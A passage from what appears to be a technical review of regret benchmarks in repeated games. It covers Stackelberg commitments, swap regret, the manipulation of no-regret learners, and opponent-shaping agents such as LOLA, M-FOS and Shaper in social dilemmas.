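|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for one round | 3 | 0 |
| Defect for one round | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate for ten rounds | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Defect for ten rounds | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The same algorithm learns to defect when it evaluates actions over single rounds and to cooperate when it evaluates them over blocks of ten, because defection looks better until the later consequences are counted.

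The price is slower learning. If the original algorithm's regret is at most *R*(*J*) after *J* choices, the new one has a policy regret of at most

τ *R*(*T*/τ) + *Tm*/τ + τ,

where τ is the block length and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The first term is the original regret spread over blocks, the second covers the *m* affected rounds in each block, and the third covers an unfinished last block. When *R* grows as the square root of the number of choices, the best block length makes the total grow as *T* to the power 2/3. The shortfall per round then falls by a factor of 10 when the game becomes 1,000 times longer. According to Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, later work proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate if the learner sees only its own payoffs.

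The guarantee for bounded memory doesn't cover grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. In Press and Dyson's notation, grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0), a rule that looks back only one round. But the rule depends on its own last move as well as the learner's, so once it defects, it keeps defecting regardless of the learner's recent actions. A learner that tries defection in the first round against grim trigger can earn at most 104 in 100 rounds, compared with 300 from constant cooperation.

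Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, point out that any opponent with a sliding window of memory can use its own moves as reminders of the distant past. They therefore study opponents who forget everything at regular intervals. Their example is a hospital that audits temporary employees, each of whom adapts to the audits for a while and then leaves. They prove that no regret-minimising algorithm exists for an opponent who never forgets.

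Arora's 2026 paper gives a slower growth rate for policy regret under different conditions. Regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes if the opponent responds to the learner's last few policies and small changes in policy cause only small changes in response. The paper also compares the learner with a more demanding benchmark, the best fixed policy, which may react to events within an episode. That policy could be tit-for-tat, whereas the 2012 guarantee compares the learner only with constant actions.

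### Comparison with strategies that react and change

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, go further and let the comparison strategy change over time as well. They call the measure Repeated Policy Regret. In terms of returns, it is

max over π′ in *C* of *U*(π′, σ) − *U*(π, σ).

Here π is the sequence of strategies the learner used, σ is the co-players' sequence, *U* is the learner's expected total return, and *C* is the set of strategy sequences allowed as comparators. The co-players' rules stay fixed, but their moves change in response to the moves played under π′.

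Liu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two players who minimise external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each per round, but each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against the other's cooperative moves would have given them 1 per round.

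Under Repeated Policy Regret, the tit-for-tat players have almost no regret. A first defection gains 0.4. The other player retaliates in the next round, which lowers the defector's payoff by 0.6 if they return to cooperating (0 instead of 0.6) or by 0.8 if they defect again (0.2 instead of 1). Only a defection in the last round avoids retaliation, so the total regret is 0.4 however long the game lasts.

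The last-round defector in the 100-round game likewise beats the benchmark only because the benchmark is limited to one fixed action. A comparator that may change its action once can also earn 302. Against this comparator, the last-round defector has a regret of 0 instead of −2, and the constant cooperator has a regret of 2.

But a comparator with too much freedom makes the measure useless. Liu and colleagues show this with a game in which the learner guesses the side of a coin that an opponent sets. The opponent can always choose the side the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time. A comparator that may change freely from round to round gets every guess right. So does a comparator that never changes its rule but remembers the whole history, because it can work out the current round from the history's length. Liu and colleagues therefore require the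 comparator to change slowly, and both the comparator and the opponents to have imperfect memory.

Their guarantees also limit how strongly opponents may react. One guarantee uses a simplified measure that considers a change of strategy in one round at a time. In a two-player game, this guarantee requires that the opponent's probability of any action vary by a factor of at most 8/7 between histories. Tit-for-tat far exceeds this limit because its probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1. Another guarantee covers opponents that look back a fixed number of rounds, give every action some minimum probability and change their strategies slowly. A version of tit-for-tat that occasionally makes mistakes would qualify.

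Liu and colleagues tested the simplified measure in a Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player does so with a probability above two thirds, so learners can easily settle on hare. The test used 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, with both players minimising the simplified measure for 100,000 steps. The learners converged more often to the better equilibrium, in which both hunt stag.

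This is evidence that the choice of regret can affect which equilibrium learners reach. It is weak evidence about whether learners can resist temptation, since a player in a Stag Hunt gains nothing by abandoning a partner who hunts stag. The learners also can't beat the best pair of fixed actions, because 1 per round is the highest payoff in the game.

### Partners that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with

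Unforgiving partners, such as grim trigger, are not the only obstacle to learning. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with all possible adaptive partners in a repeated game, even if each partner is sure to cooperate with some stationary strategy. According to Liu and colleagues, their measure, adaptive regret, is the same as Repeated Policy Regret when memory is unlimited.

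A learner can fail to reach cooperation even with a forgiving partner. Suppose the partner starts to cooperate once the learner has repeated a particular action, A or B, for long enough, but gives no sign of which action it requires or for how long. If the learner tries A for a while and then switches to B, there is a partner that required A and would have cooperated after one more round. When the learner returns to A and waits longer, the partner can require a longer wait too. A learner that never gives up on A fails against a partner that requires B. In each case the learner never reaches cooperation, although it could still do so after any mistake, and a player that repeated the right action from the start would have succeeded.

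Real partners are seldom this perverse, but even assuming that they are sensible doesn't guarantee that a newcomer will do well with them. Loftin and colleagues considered a population whose members each have low external regret and who, when paired with each other, do about as well as in some equilibrium of the one-round game that no other equilibrium beats for both players. Members of such a population might begin with a private code, a few moves that signal what kind of player they are, and fall back on a cautious strategy when their partner gets the code wrong.

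The newcomer can succeed if it first observes members of the population playing each other. It can imitate a member until play settles into a good pattern, then commit to a strategy that makes it worthwhile for a low-regret partner to continue that pattern. It therefore doesn't have to imitate members for the whole game, which would require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the game's length.

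However, the standard of success is low in a prisoner's dilemma. Loftin and colleagues measure altruistic regret, which is how far the partner's payoff falls below what it would get in the worst of these undominated equilibria. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so a newcomer has zero altruistic regret if it and its partner both defect in every round.

### Unilateral and joint benchmarks

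The unilateral constant benchmark replaces one player's choices with a fixed action. The joint constant benchmark gives every player a fixed action, chosen to maximize the group's total return. In 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the joint benchmark is 600 for the pair, or 300 per player, while the unilateral benchmark depends on the co-player.

| Co-player | Best fixed action | Unilateral benchmark |
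|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | Cooperate | 300 |
| Always cooperates | Defect | 500 |
| Always defects | Defect | 100 |
| Has learned to defect against any fixed action | Defect | 100 |

The case in the last row is common in experiments with independent learners, which exploit a constant cooperator and defend themselves against a constant defector. Two learners that cooperated throughout would each earn 300, which is three times the unilateral benchmark but only equal to the joint one. When the co-player learns a best response to whatever it faces, the unilateral benchmark is a restricted form of the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a fixed, possibly random, strategy.

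A learner that beats the unilateral benchmark has gained by varying its actions, possibly through adaptive cooperation. Suppose half of a learner's partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect. Over 100 rounds, constant cooperation averages 150 and constant defection 102, while a learner that plays tit-for-tat averages 199.5, which is 33 per cent more than the best fixed action. But if the benchmark may use a different fixed action for each type of partner, it averages 200, slightly more than the learner. An experimenter should therefore state whether the benchmark uses one fixed action for all partners or chooses one for each type.

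The gain might also come at the co-player's expense, as with the last-round defection. Comparing the group's total with the joint benchmark reveals this. The last-round defector and its tit-for-tat partner earn 302 and 297, a total of 599, 1 less than two constant cooperators earn.

If the payoffs are the same in every round, no group can beat the joint benchmark on total return, because the benchmark always repeats the combination of actions with the highest single-round total. Turn-taking can at most match it. A group can do better only when past actions change later payoffs. Suppose boats that fish every season earn 3 each, while boats that rest for one season earn 8 each in the next. Alternating between rest and fishing averages 4 per season, more than either constant action, even though no boat reacts to another.

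Pant and Yu report margins of 0.62 to 1.29 per cent in games where the players' actions change their loyalty to the team, so a gain over either a joint or a unilateral benchmark is possible. If the agents beat a joint benchmark on total return, the group would have gained by changing its behaviour over time, either on a schedule or in reaction to events. A gain over a unilateral benchmark would not show whether the other players gained or lost.

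## Fixed commitment against an opponent that learns

A co-player that learns will eventually adjust to any fixed strategy. The natural stationary benchmark against it is therefore the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn from a fixed strategy once the co-player has adjusted to it.

### The Stackelberg value

Researchers in this field call the player who commits the optimiser and the other player the learner. The optimiser chooses a mix *x*, meaning fixed odds over its actions, and the learner replies with *a*(*x*), its best action against that mix. If *w* is the optimiser's expected payoff in a round, the Stackelberg value is

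*V* = max over *x* of *w*(*x*, *a*(*x*)).

When several replies are equally good for the learner, the definition uses the one the optimiser prefers. *V* is at least as high as the optimiser's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, because the optimiser can commit to its equilibrium strategy.

The best commitment may be cooperative or selfish, depending on the dilemma. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma used so far, the Stag Hunt that Liu and colleagues tested, and a game of Chicken. In this game of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1.

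| Game | Best commitment | Learner's reply | Optimiser's payoff (*V*) | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | Hunt stag | Hunt stag | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 1 |

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proved that an optimiser can earn an average arbitrarily close to *V* against any learner with no external regret by playing the same mixed strategy in every round. Because that strategy never changes, a given inferior reply lowers the learner's expected payoff by the same amount each time. The learner can therefore play inferior replies only in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

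Ties complicate the proof because the best commitment often leaves the learner indifferent between two replies. The optimiser then changes its action probabilities slightly to make the reply it wants strictly better for the learner, which slightly lowers the optimiser's payoff per round. This is possible unless some mix of the learner's other actions does at least as well as that reply whatever the optimiser plays.

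### A schedule that beats every commitment

Deng and colleagues also described a game in which a changing strategy earns much more than *V*. The optimiser chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus, which in the original game shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

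The optimiser can gain only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it commits to playing Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner plays Middle and the optimiser gets −2. If the probability is between 1/11 and 1/2, the learner plays Right, but the optimiser plays Top too often to average more than 0. If the probability is below 1/11, the learner plays Left and the optimiser gets 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

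Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and plays the action with the highest total.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

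After 500 rounds the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, so its total drops to Right's after 50 rounds. Middle is now the learner's best action, but it gains only 1 per round, so its total takes all 500 remaining rounds to return to 0. The learner therefore plays Right until the end, and the optimiser averages 0.9 per round. With a smaller bonus and a longer game, the average approaches 1.

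The schedule works against the class of algorithms that Deng and colleagues call mean-based. Such an algorithm almost never plays an action whose total is far behind another's. More exactly, in a game of *T* rounds, it plays an action with probability at most γ if the action's total is more than γ*T* below another's. The γ is a tolerance that shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, not a discount factor. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based.

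A mean-based learner is slow to respond because it gives the first round as much weight as the latest one. Right is a good reply to the optimiser's average behaviour over the whole game, but a poor reply to its current behaviour. Multiplicative weights also changes its action probabilities gradually, so the optimiser loses payoff in some rounds around each change. With a standard learning rate, the schedule earns about 0.57 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.86 over 100,000.

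*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows how to calculate the most an optimiser could get from any learner with no external regret, even one designed to favour the optimiser as much as possible. For this table the maximum is about 1.05 per round, so the schedule comes close to it.

In this example, the optimiser follows a schedule without reacting to anything, and the schedule depends on knowing when the game ends. If the optimiser kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the learner would move to Middle and the optimiser would lose 2 per round, which would cancel its whole gain in another 450 rounds.

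This limits what an experimenter can learn by varying the game's length. The margin from a last-round defection shrinks in longer games, but a schedule that switches at the halfway point keeps its margin at any length. An agent retrained for each length could therefore show a steady margin without responding to its co-player. Testing a trained agent in games longer than those it trained on would be more informative.

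### Who pays for the gain

The learner earns nothing over the 1,000 rounds, the same as if the optimiser had committed to a fair mix of Top and Bottom and the learner had replied with Right. The optimiser earns 900 with the schedule, compared with 0 under that commitment.

The learner does lose by other comparisons. The optimiser could also earn its Stackelberg value of 0 by playing Top in every round, which would give the learner 100. The learner forgoes another 450 by playing Right instead of Middle in the last 450 rounds. Middle would have changed the optimiser's payoff in those rounds from 2 to −2, so the optimiser's whole gain depends on the learner not playing its best reply.

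The pair's total return rises by 900, but calling this cooperation would be misleading. The optimiser keeps all of the increase, and the learner plays Right only because of outdated totals. The joint constant benchmark is also much higher, since the pair would earn 2,000 by playing Bottom and Right in every round. An experimenter who recorded only the pair's total would see an improvement over the best commitment but not that it all went to one player.

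### Learners that hold the optimiser to the Stackelberg value

A stronger form of regret detects the learner's mistake. Swap regret compares the learner's play with what it would have earned by consistently replacing one action with another. Let *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ again be the moves of the learner and its co-player in round *t*, and *u* the learner's payoff. Then

swap regret = max over φ of Σ [ *u*(φ(*a*ₜ), *b*ₜ) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ) ],

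where φ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, possibly the action itself. External regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one.

In the example, the learner's external regret is zero, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that a learner with no swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record, which soon shows that Middle would be better.

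Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser can't average more than *V* against such a learner, apart from an amount that vanishes as the game gets longer. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the optimiser played Top and Bottom in some proportion. Right must be close to a best reply to that proportion, or the learner would have swap regret. The optimiser could therefore have committed to the same proportion and received the same reply, so it earned at most about *V* in those rounds. The same holds for every other group, and therefore for the whole game.

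The limit may take many rounds to have much effect. Hartline shows that the optimiser's surplus per round is at most *C* times the learner's swap regret per round, where *C* depends on the game and can be very large. In his example, the optimiser gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner gets a small payoff, say 0.01, if it plays Right against Up. All other payoffs are 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with a swap regret of 0.005 per round can let the optimiser earn 0.5 per round. If total swap regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the per-round regret takes about 40,000 rounds to fall to 0.005.

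Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if an algorithm has a swap regret of *R* on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimiser earns *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the whole game. In this game, the optimiser receives half of whatever the learner would gain from the best swap. A learner that replies optimally gains nothing by swapping, so no commitment earns more than 0, but an optimiser that recreates the original payoff sequence earns *R*/2. Because the game is built to fit the algorithm, the result doesn't imply that the algorithm is exploitable in any particular social dilemma.

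Low swap regret protects a learner from manipulation, but it doesn't ensure that the learner earns as much as it could. Brown and colleagues studied games in which both players have no swap regret. They found that in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one player could earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy, the best fixed mix of actions to commit to.

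### What this means for the prisoner's dilemma

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser can't earn more than *V* even against an ordinary no-regret learner if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only possible swaps are always playing the first, always playing the second, or exchanging them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so a learner with no external regret has no swap regret either.

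A learner with no external regret defects in almost every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so no strategy, including tit-for-tat, can average more than 1 per round against it. Players have more than two actions in the public goods game, but contributing always loses money, so a no-regret learner's average contribution falls to zero.

An optimiser that plays tit-for-tat does much better against the learner that Arora, Dekel and Tewari designed, which evaluates its actions over blocks of rounds. Both players then get nearly 3 per round, compared with the Stackelberg value of 1.

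The difference arises because tit-for-tat is a stationary rule that responds to the learner's moves, and the Stackelberg value covers only commitments that ignore them. A return above *V* can therefore come from a stationary policy that promotes cooperation or from a schedule that exploits a slow learner. Comparing the learner's payoff with what it would have received under the best commitment helps distinguish the two cases.

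### Private information

Mansour and colleagues extended these results to Bayesian games, in which each round begins with a randomly drawn context that only the learner sees, such as how much a buyer values an item. A fixed mix of actions still secures the Stackelberg value, which is now an average over the contexts.

A learner might try to protect itself by running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each context. Mansour and colleagues found games in which this fails, because an optimiser that changes its strategy over time earns more than the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round. The separate algorithms still limit the optimiser to at most what it could earn if it also saw the context and could choose a different commitment for each one.

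Mansour and colleagues proposed a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, which considers swaps between complete plans that assign an action to every context. Keeping the learner's polytope swap regret low is enough to limit the optimiser to the Stackelberg value. But their method must track every plan, and three actions and ten contexts already give 59,049 plans. They left open whether low polytope swap regret is also necessary.

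*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) answers one version of this question with another measure, profile swap regret. It divides the average record of play into parts, each with one fixed strategy for each player, and adds up what the learner could have gained by replying optimally in each part. The division used is the one that makes this sum smallest. Low profile swap regret is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation in Bayesian games, and in games such as poker where players act several times in sequence. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that keep the optimiser's total surplus to the order of the square root of the number of rounds.

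### Two or more learners

A fixed commitment may not secure the Stackelberg value against more than one learner. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, shows this with two learners who each get 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and 0 otherwise. A third player has only one possible action, and gets 1 if both learners choose B and 0 if both choose A. The third player's Stackelberg value is 1, because the definition assumes the learners play the equilibrium that the third player prefers. But the learners can both play A from the start and have no regret, which leaves the third player with 0.

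The failure doesn't depend on that favourable definition. In D'Andrea's second example, the third player, the optimiser, gets 0 in every equilibrium between the learners. But the learners rotate through three outcomes (both choosing A, both choosing B, and one particular mismatch), which give the optimiser 0, 0 and −1, an average of −1/3. Neither learner has any regret, since they match in two rounds out of three and no swap would do better. The optimiser can secure only a lower amount, its payoff in the worst correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play from which no learner gains by swapping one action for another.

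The upper limit also fails. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider an optimiser that chooses 0 or 1 while two learners each try to match it. The optimiser earns a payoff of 1 whenever the learners' choices differ. Both learners use a standard algorithm with no swap regret and randomise independently.

If the optimiser alternates between 0 and 1, each learner stays close to even odds, so their choices differ about half the time. If it tosses a fair coin, one number comes up more often by chance and both learners lean towards it, so their choices differ less often. Alternation therefore beats every fixed mix, although the optimiser again doesn't react to the learners. Collina and colleagues prove a margin of only about 0.00001 per round, but the true margin is probably larger.

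Collina and colleagues also designed algorithms that restore the upper limit when all the learners use them together. The learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves in every round, but they don't need to share random numbers. Most experiments with independent learners lack this coordination, so a benchmark based on the two-player Stackelberg value may be too high or too low.

### Finding a better strategy

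These theorems prove that a changing strategy can beat the best fixed one in some games, but not that an agent trained by trial and error will find it. The optimiser in Deng and colleagues' example knows the payoffs, the type of learner and the length of the game. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) proves that, even with full knowledge, computing the best strategy against one simple learner can be hard.

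An optimiser that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may not even reach the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimiser's payoff below the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The optimiser can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates its strategy, because it can then use the learner's behaviour to estimate the learner's payoffs and commit accordingly.

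The type of learner also affects how long the search takes. Brown and colleagues describe a family of games in which an optimiser can find its Stackelberg strategy fairly quickly against any learner with no swap regret, but needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner. The slow memory that makes a mean-based learner exploitable also delays its reply to each new commitment, so an optimiser that starts without knowledge of the game may need a very long time to find a commitment that works.

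## Trained agents that influence how other agents learn

An agent can learn by trial and error to choose actions for their effect on what a co-player will learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In most experiments the co-player is a naive learner, which keeps adjusting its policy to raise its own return and treats everyone else as a fixed part of the environment.

Many of these experiments use the same prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.

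| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Some papers subtract 2 from every payoff. The scores below have the 2 added back, so mutual defection always gives each player 0 per round and mutual cooperation gives each player 1. The joint constant benchmark is a total of 2 per round, which no pair can beat.

### LOLA looks one update ahead

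Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the first opponent-shaping algorithm, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes its parameters θ₁ in the direction that raises its return *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), holding the co-player's parameters θ₂ still. LOLA instead raises

*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × the gradient of *V*₂ with respect to θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the update that a naive co-player would make next, with step size η. This update depends on θ₁, so LOLA can calculate how changing its own policy would alter what the co-player learns.

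A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *p* after the co-player cooperates and never cooperates after a defection. The co-player cooperates with probability *q* in every round. Over a long game, the average payoffs are

*V*₁ = (2 − *p*)*q* and *V*₂ = (2*p* − 1)*q*.

An ordinary learner reduces *p*, because *V*₁ falls at a rate of *q* as *p* rises. But the co-player's next update adds η(2*p* − 1) to *q*, so raising *p* also makes the co-player cooperate more. LOLA accounts for this effect, which makes the slope of its return with respect to *p* η(5 − 4*p*) − *q*. With η = 0.1, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, the slope is +0.1, compared with −0.2 for the ordinary learner, so LOLA rewards cooperation more often. If *q* is 0.6 instead, LOLA's slope is −0.3, and it starts to exploit the co-player.

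*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners averaged 0.02 each, and two LOLA agents averaged 0.91 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.70 and the naive learner earned 0.48.

LOLA has to know the co-player's parameters and learning rule, and it looks only a short way ahead. It also assumes that the co-player is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, each player gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. Two LOLA agents each drove straight to teach the other to swerve, so they averaged −85.96 each, when always swerving would have earned them 0.

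*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in the prisoner's dilemma. Two LOLA agents learn to cooperate if they simulate only a few of each other's updates, but if they simulate 20, each tries to extort the other and both score poorly. The simulated co-player starts with the real co-player's policy, so after a few updates it still resembles an agent that can resist extortion, but after 20 it resembles a naive learner that would give in.

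### M-FOS and Shaper treat episodes as steps

Lu and colleagues' algorithm, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), removes the need to differentiate through the co-player's update. It defines a larger game in which each step is an episode of the original game. The state is the two policies the players just used, the action is the agent's policy for the next episode, and the reward is that episode's return. The co-player updates its policy between episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search can train the agent to maximise its total return over 100 episodes.

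Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough. It then alternated between an extortionate policy and defection, and the learner's policy swung back and forth in response. M-FOS averaged 1.49 per round and the learner −0.14.

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified this design in an algorithm called Shaper. It replaces M-FOS's two networks, one that chooses policies and one that plays the game, with a single recurrent network. The network keeps an internal memory across rounds and episodes, so it can react both to the co-player's last few moves and to changes in the co-player's policy over many episodes.

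Khan and colleagues also tested the Good Shepherd, an earlier method that trains one policy and keeps it fixed while the co-player learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, this policy's moves depend only on the previous round. The table shows the average score per round against naive learners. Lu and colleagues computed returns and learning updates exactly, whereas Khan and colleagues' learners had to estimate them from play, so scores are comparable only within each experiment.

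| Experiment | Agent | Agent's score | Naive learner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Another naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| | LOLA | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| | M-FOS | 1.49 | −0.14 | 1.35 |
| Khan and colleagues | Another naive learner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Good Shepherd (fixed policy) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| | M-FOS | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| | Shaper | 1.9 | −0.8 | 1.1 |

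All the shaping agents beat the best fixed action. A constant defector earns about 0 once the learner has also learned to defect, and a constant cooperator ends up with −1. None of the pairs reaches the joint benchmark of 2. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, two agents earned more for themselves than the fixed policy did, but the fixed policy produced a higher combined total than either of them.

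### What a fixed policy with memory could earn

A fixed policy that reacts to the previous round is a harder benchmark to beat than a fixed action. One such policy, described earlier, cooperates with probability *p* after the co-player cooperates and never after a defection. If *p* is above one half, the co-player's best reply in a long game is to cooperate in every round.

| *p* | Agent's score | Co-player's score |
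|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 |
| 5/7 (extortion, agent gains three times as much) | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 |

No fixed policy of any memory length can average more than 1.5 against a co-player that replies optimally. The co-player can always get at least 0 by defecting, and it gets less than 0 if the agent cooperates less than half as often as the co-player does. At *p* = 1/2 the co-player gains nothing from cooperating, so a gradual learner would have no reason to start. The best fixed policy against a real learner therefore probably has to average less than 1.5.

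Learning to extort is therefore not enough to beat the best stationary policy, because extortion strategies are stationary rules with one round of memory. Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy and computes a near-optimal reply before each episode. M-FOS can't gain by changing its policy against such a co-player. It learned a policy close to extortion and averaged 1.29, the same value as in the middle row of the table.

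The results against naive learners are different. M-FOS's score of 1.49 nearly equals the limit, even though it includes the early episodes in which M-FOS was still teaching the learner to cooperate. Shaper's 1.9 is well above the limit, which is possible only because the learner responds badly. The learner averaged −0.8, although defecting in every round would have guaranteed it at least 0. As with the schedule that exploits a mean-based learner, the agent gains from the learner's slow adjustment.

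A naive learner might also reply badly to a fixed policy, so a direct test would need to pit the best fixed one-round policy against the same learner. None of these experiments establishes what that policy would earn. The Good Shepherd is the closest comparison, and Shaper beat it by 0.9 per round. But The Good Shepherd's score of 1.0 may be too low a benchmark, since Meulemans and colleagues trained fixed one-round policies that did extort naive learners. Shaper very likely beats every fixed one-round policy in this game, but the margin is unknown.

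Whether M-FOS counts as stationary depends on how the state is defined. M-FOS chooses its next policy from the two current policies alone, so it is a stationary policy in the larger game where each episode is a step. The naive learner's update also depends only on those two policies, so by the theorem for Markov decision processes, some stationary policy is optimal in the larger game, apart from the effect of the game's known end.

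Khan and colleagues tested whether memory across episodes lets an agent respond when its co-player changes. The co-player, a naive learner, stopped learning after two episodes. With memory across episodes, Shaper switched to defection once its moves no longer affected what the co-player learned, so it averaged 1.2 and the co-player 0.0. Without that memory, Shaper kept playing its old strategy and averaged 0.75, while the co-player got 0.25.

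### The Coin Game and a larger grid world

In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a three-by-three grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player therefore gains by taking every coin, but both do better if they each take only their own colour.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a naive learner that used PPO, a common policy-gradient method. M-FOS scored 44.26 and the learner scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, while two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. Some of the gain over the naive learner may not have come from shaping, because Khan and colleagues found that a skilled agent could collect the coins before a beginner reached them, which left the beginner with little to learn from. They changed how players see the grid so that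 beginners could learn, and obtained the following scores per episode.

| Agent | Agent's score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd (fixed policy) | 5.44 | −4.17 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| M-FOS | 3.13 | 2.27 |
| Another naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The Good Shepherd, which here reacts only to the current positions of the players and coins, scored highest. Khan and colleagues explain that these positions often reveal what a player has just done. For example, if both players and a coin are on one square, somebody has probably just taken a coin there. A stationary policy can therefore punish and reward without memory, and the Coin Game results provide no evidence that shaping agents beat such policies. M-FOS earned less than the Good Shepherd, but M-FOS and its co-player together earned 5.40, about four times as much as the Good Shepherd and its co-player.

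Memory was more useful in a larger game that Khan and colleagues call IPD in the Matrix. Players with a limited view collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins on an eight-by-eight grid. When they interact, each player's mix of coins determines how likely it is to cooperate. Shaper earned 22.44 per episode against a naive learner, which earned 21.49. Two naive learners playing each other earned 5.56 each. The Good Shepherd, a trained fixed policy, earned 16.16 and its co-player 24.35. Shaper earned 39 per cent more than the Good Shepherd, although a fixed policy with memory within the episode might have narrowed the gap.

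Shaper achieved this by collecting most of the defect coins at the start, which left the learner with mainly cooperate coins. The learner then received some reward for cooperating and began to prefer it. The result was good for both players, but it came from limiting the learner's choices as well as rewarding its behaviour.

### COALA-PG and cooperation between shapers

Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which learns from records of many episodes and needs no access to the co-player's parameters, learning rule or gradients. It corrects an error in how earlier methods weighed present and future rewards. A naive learner usually plays a batch of *B* episodes in parallel and averages over them to make one update, so a single action has only about 1/*B* of the influence on what it learns. COALA-PG gives each action the weight

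(1/*B*) × (return in the rest of this episode + return in all later episodes of the whole batch).

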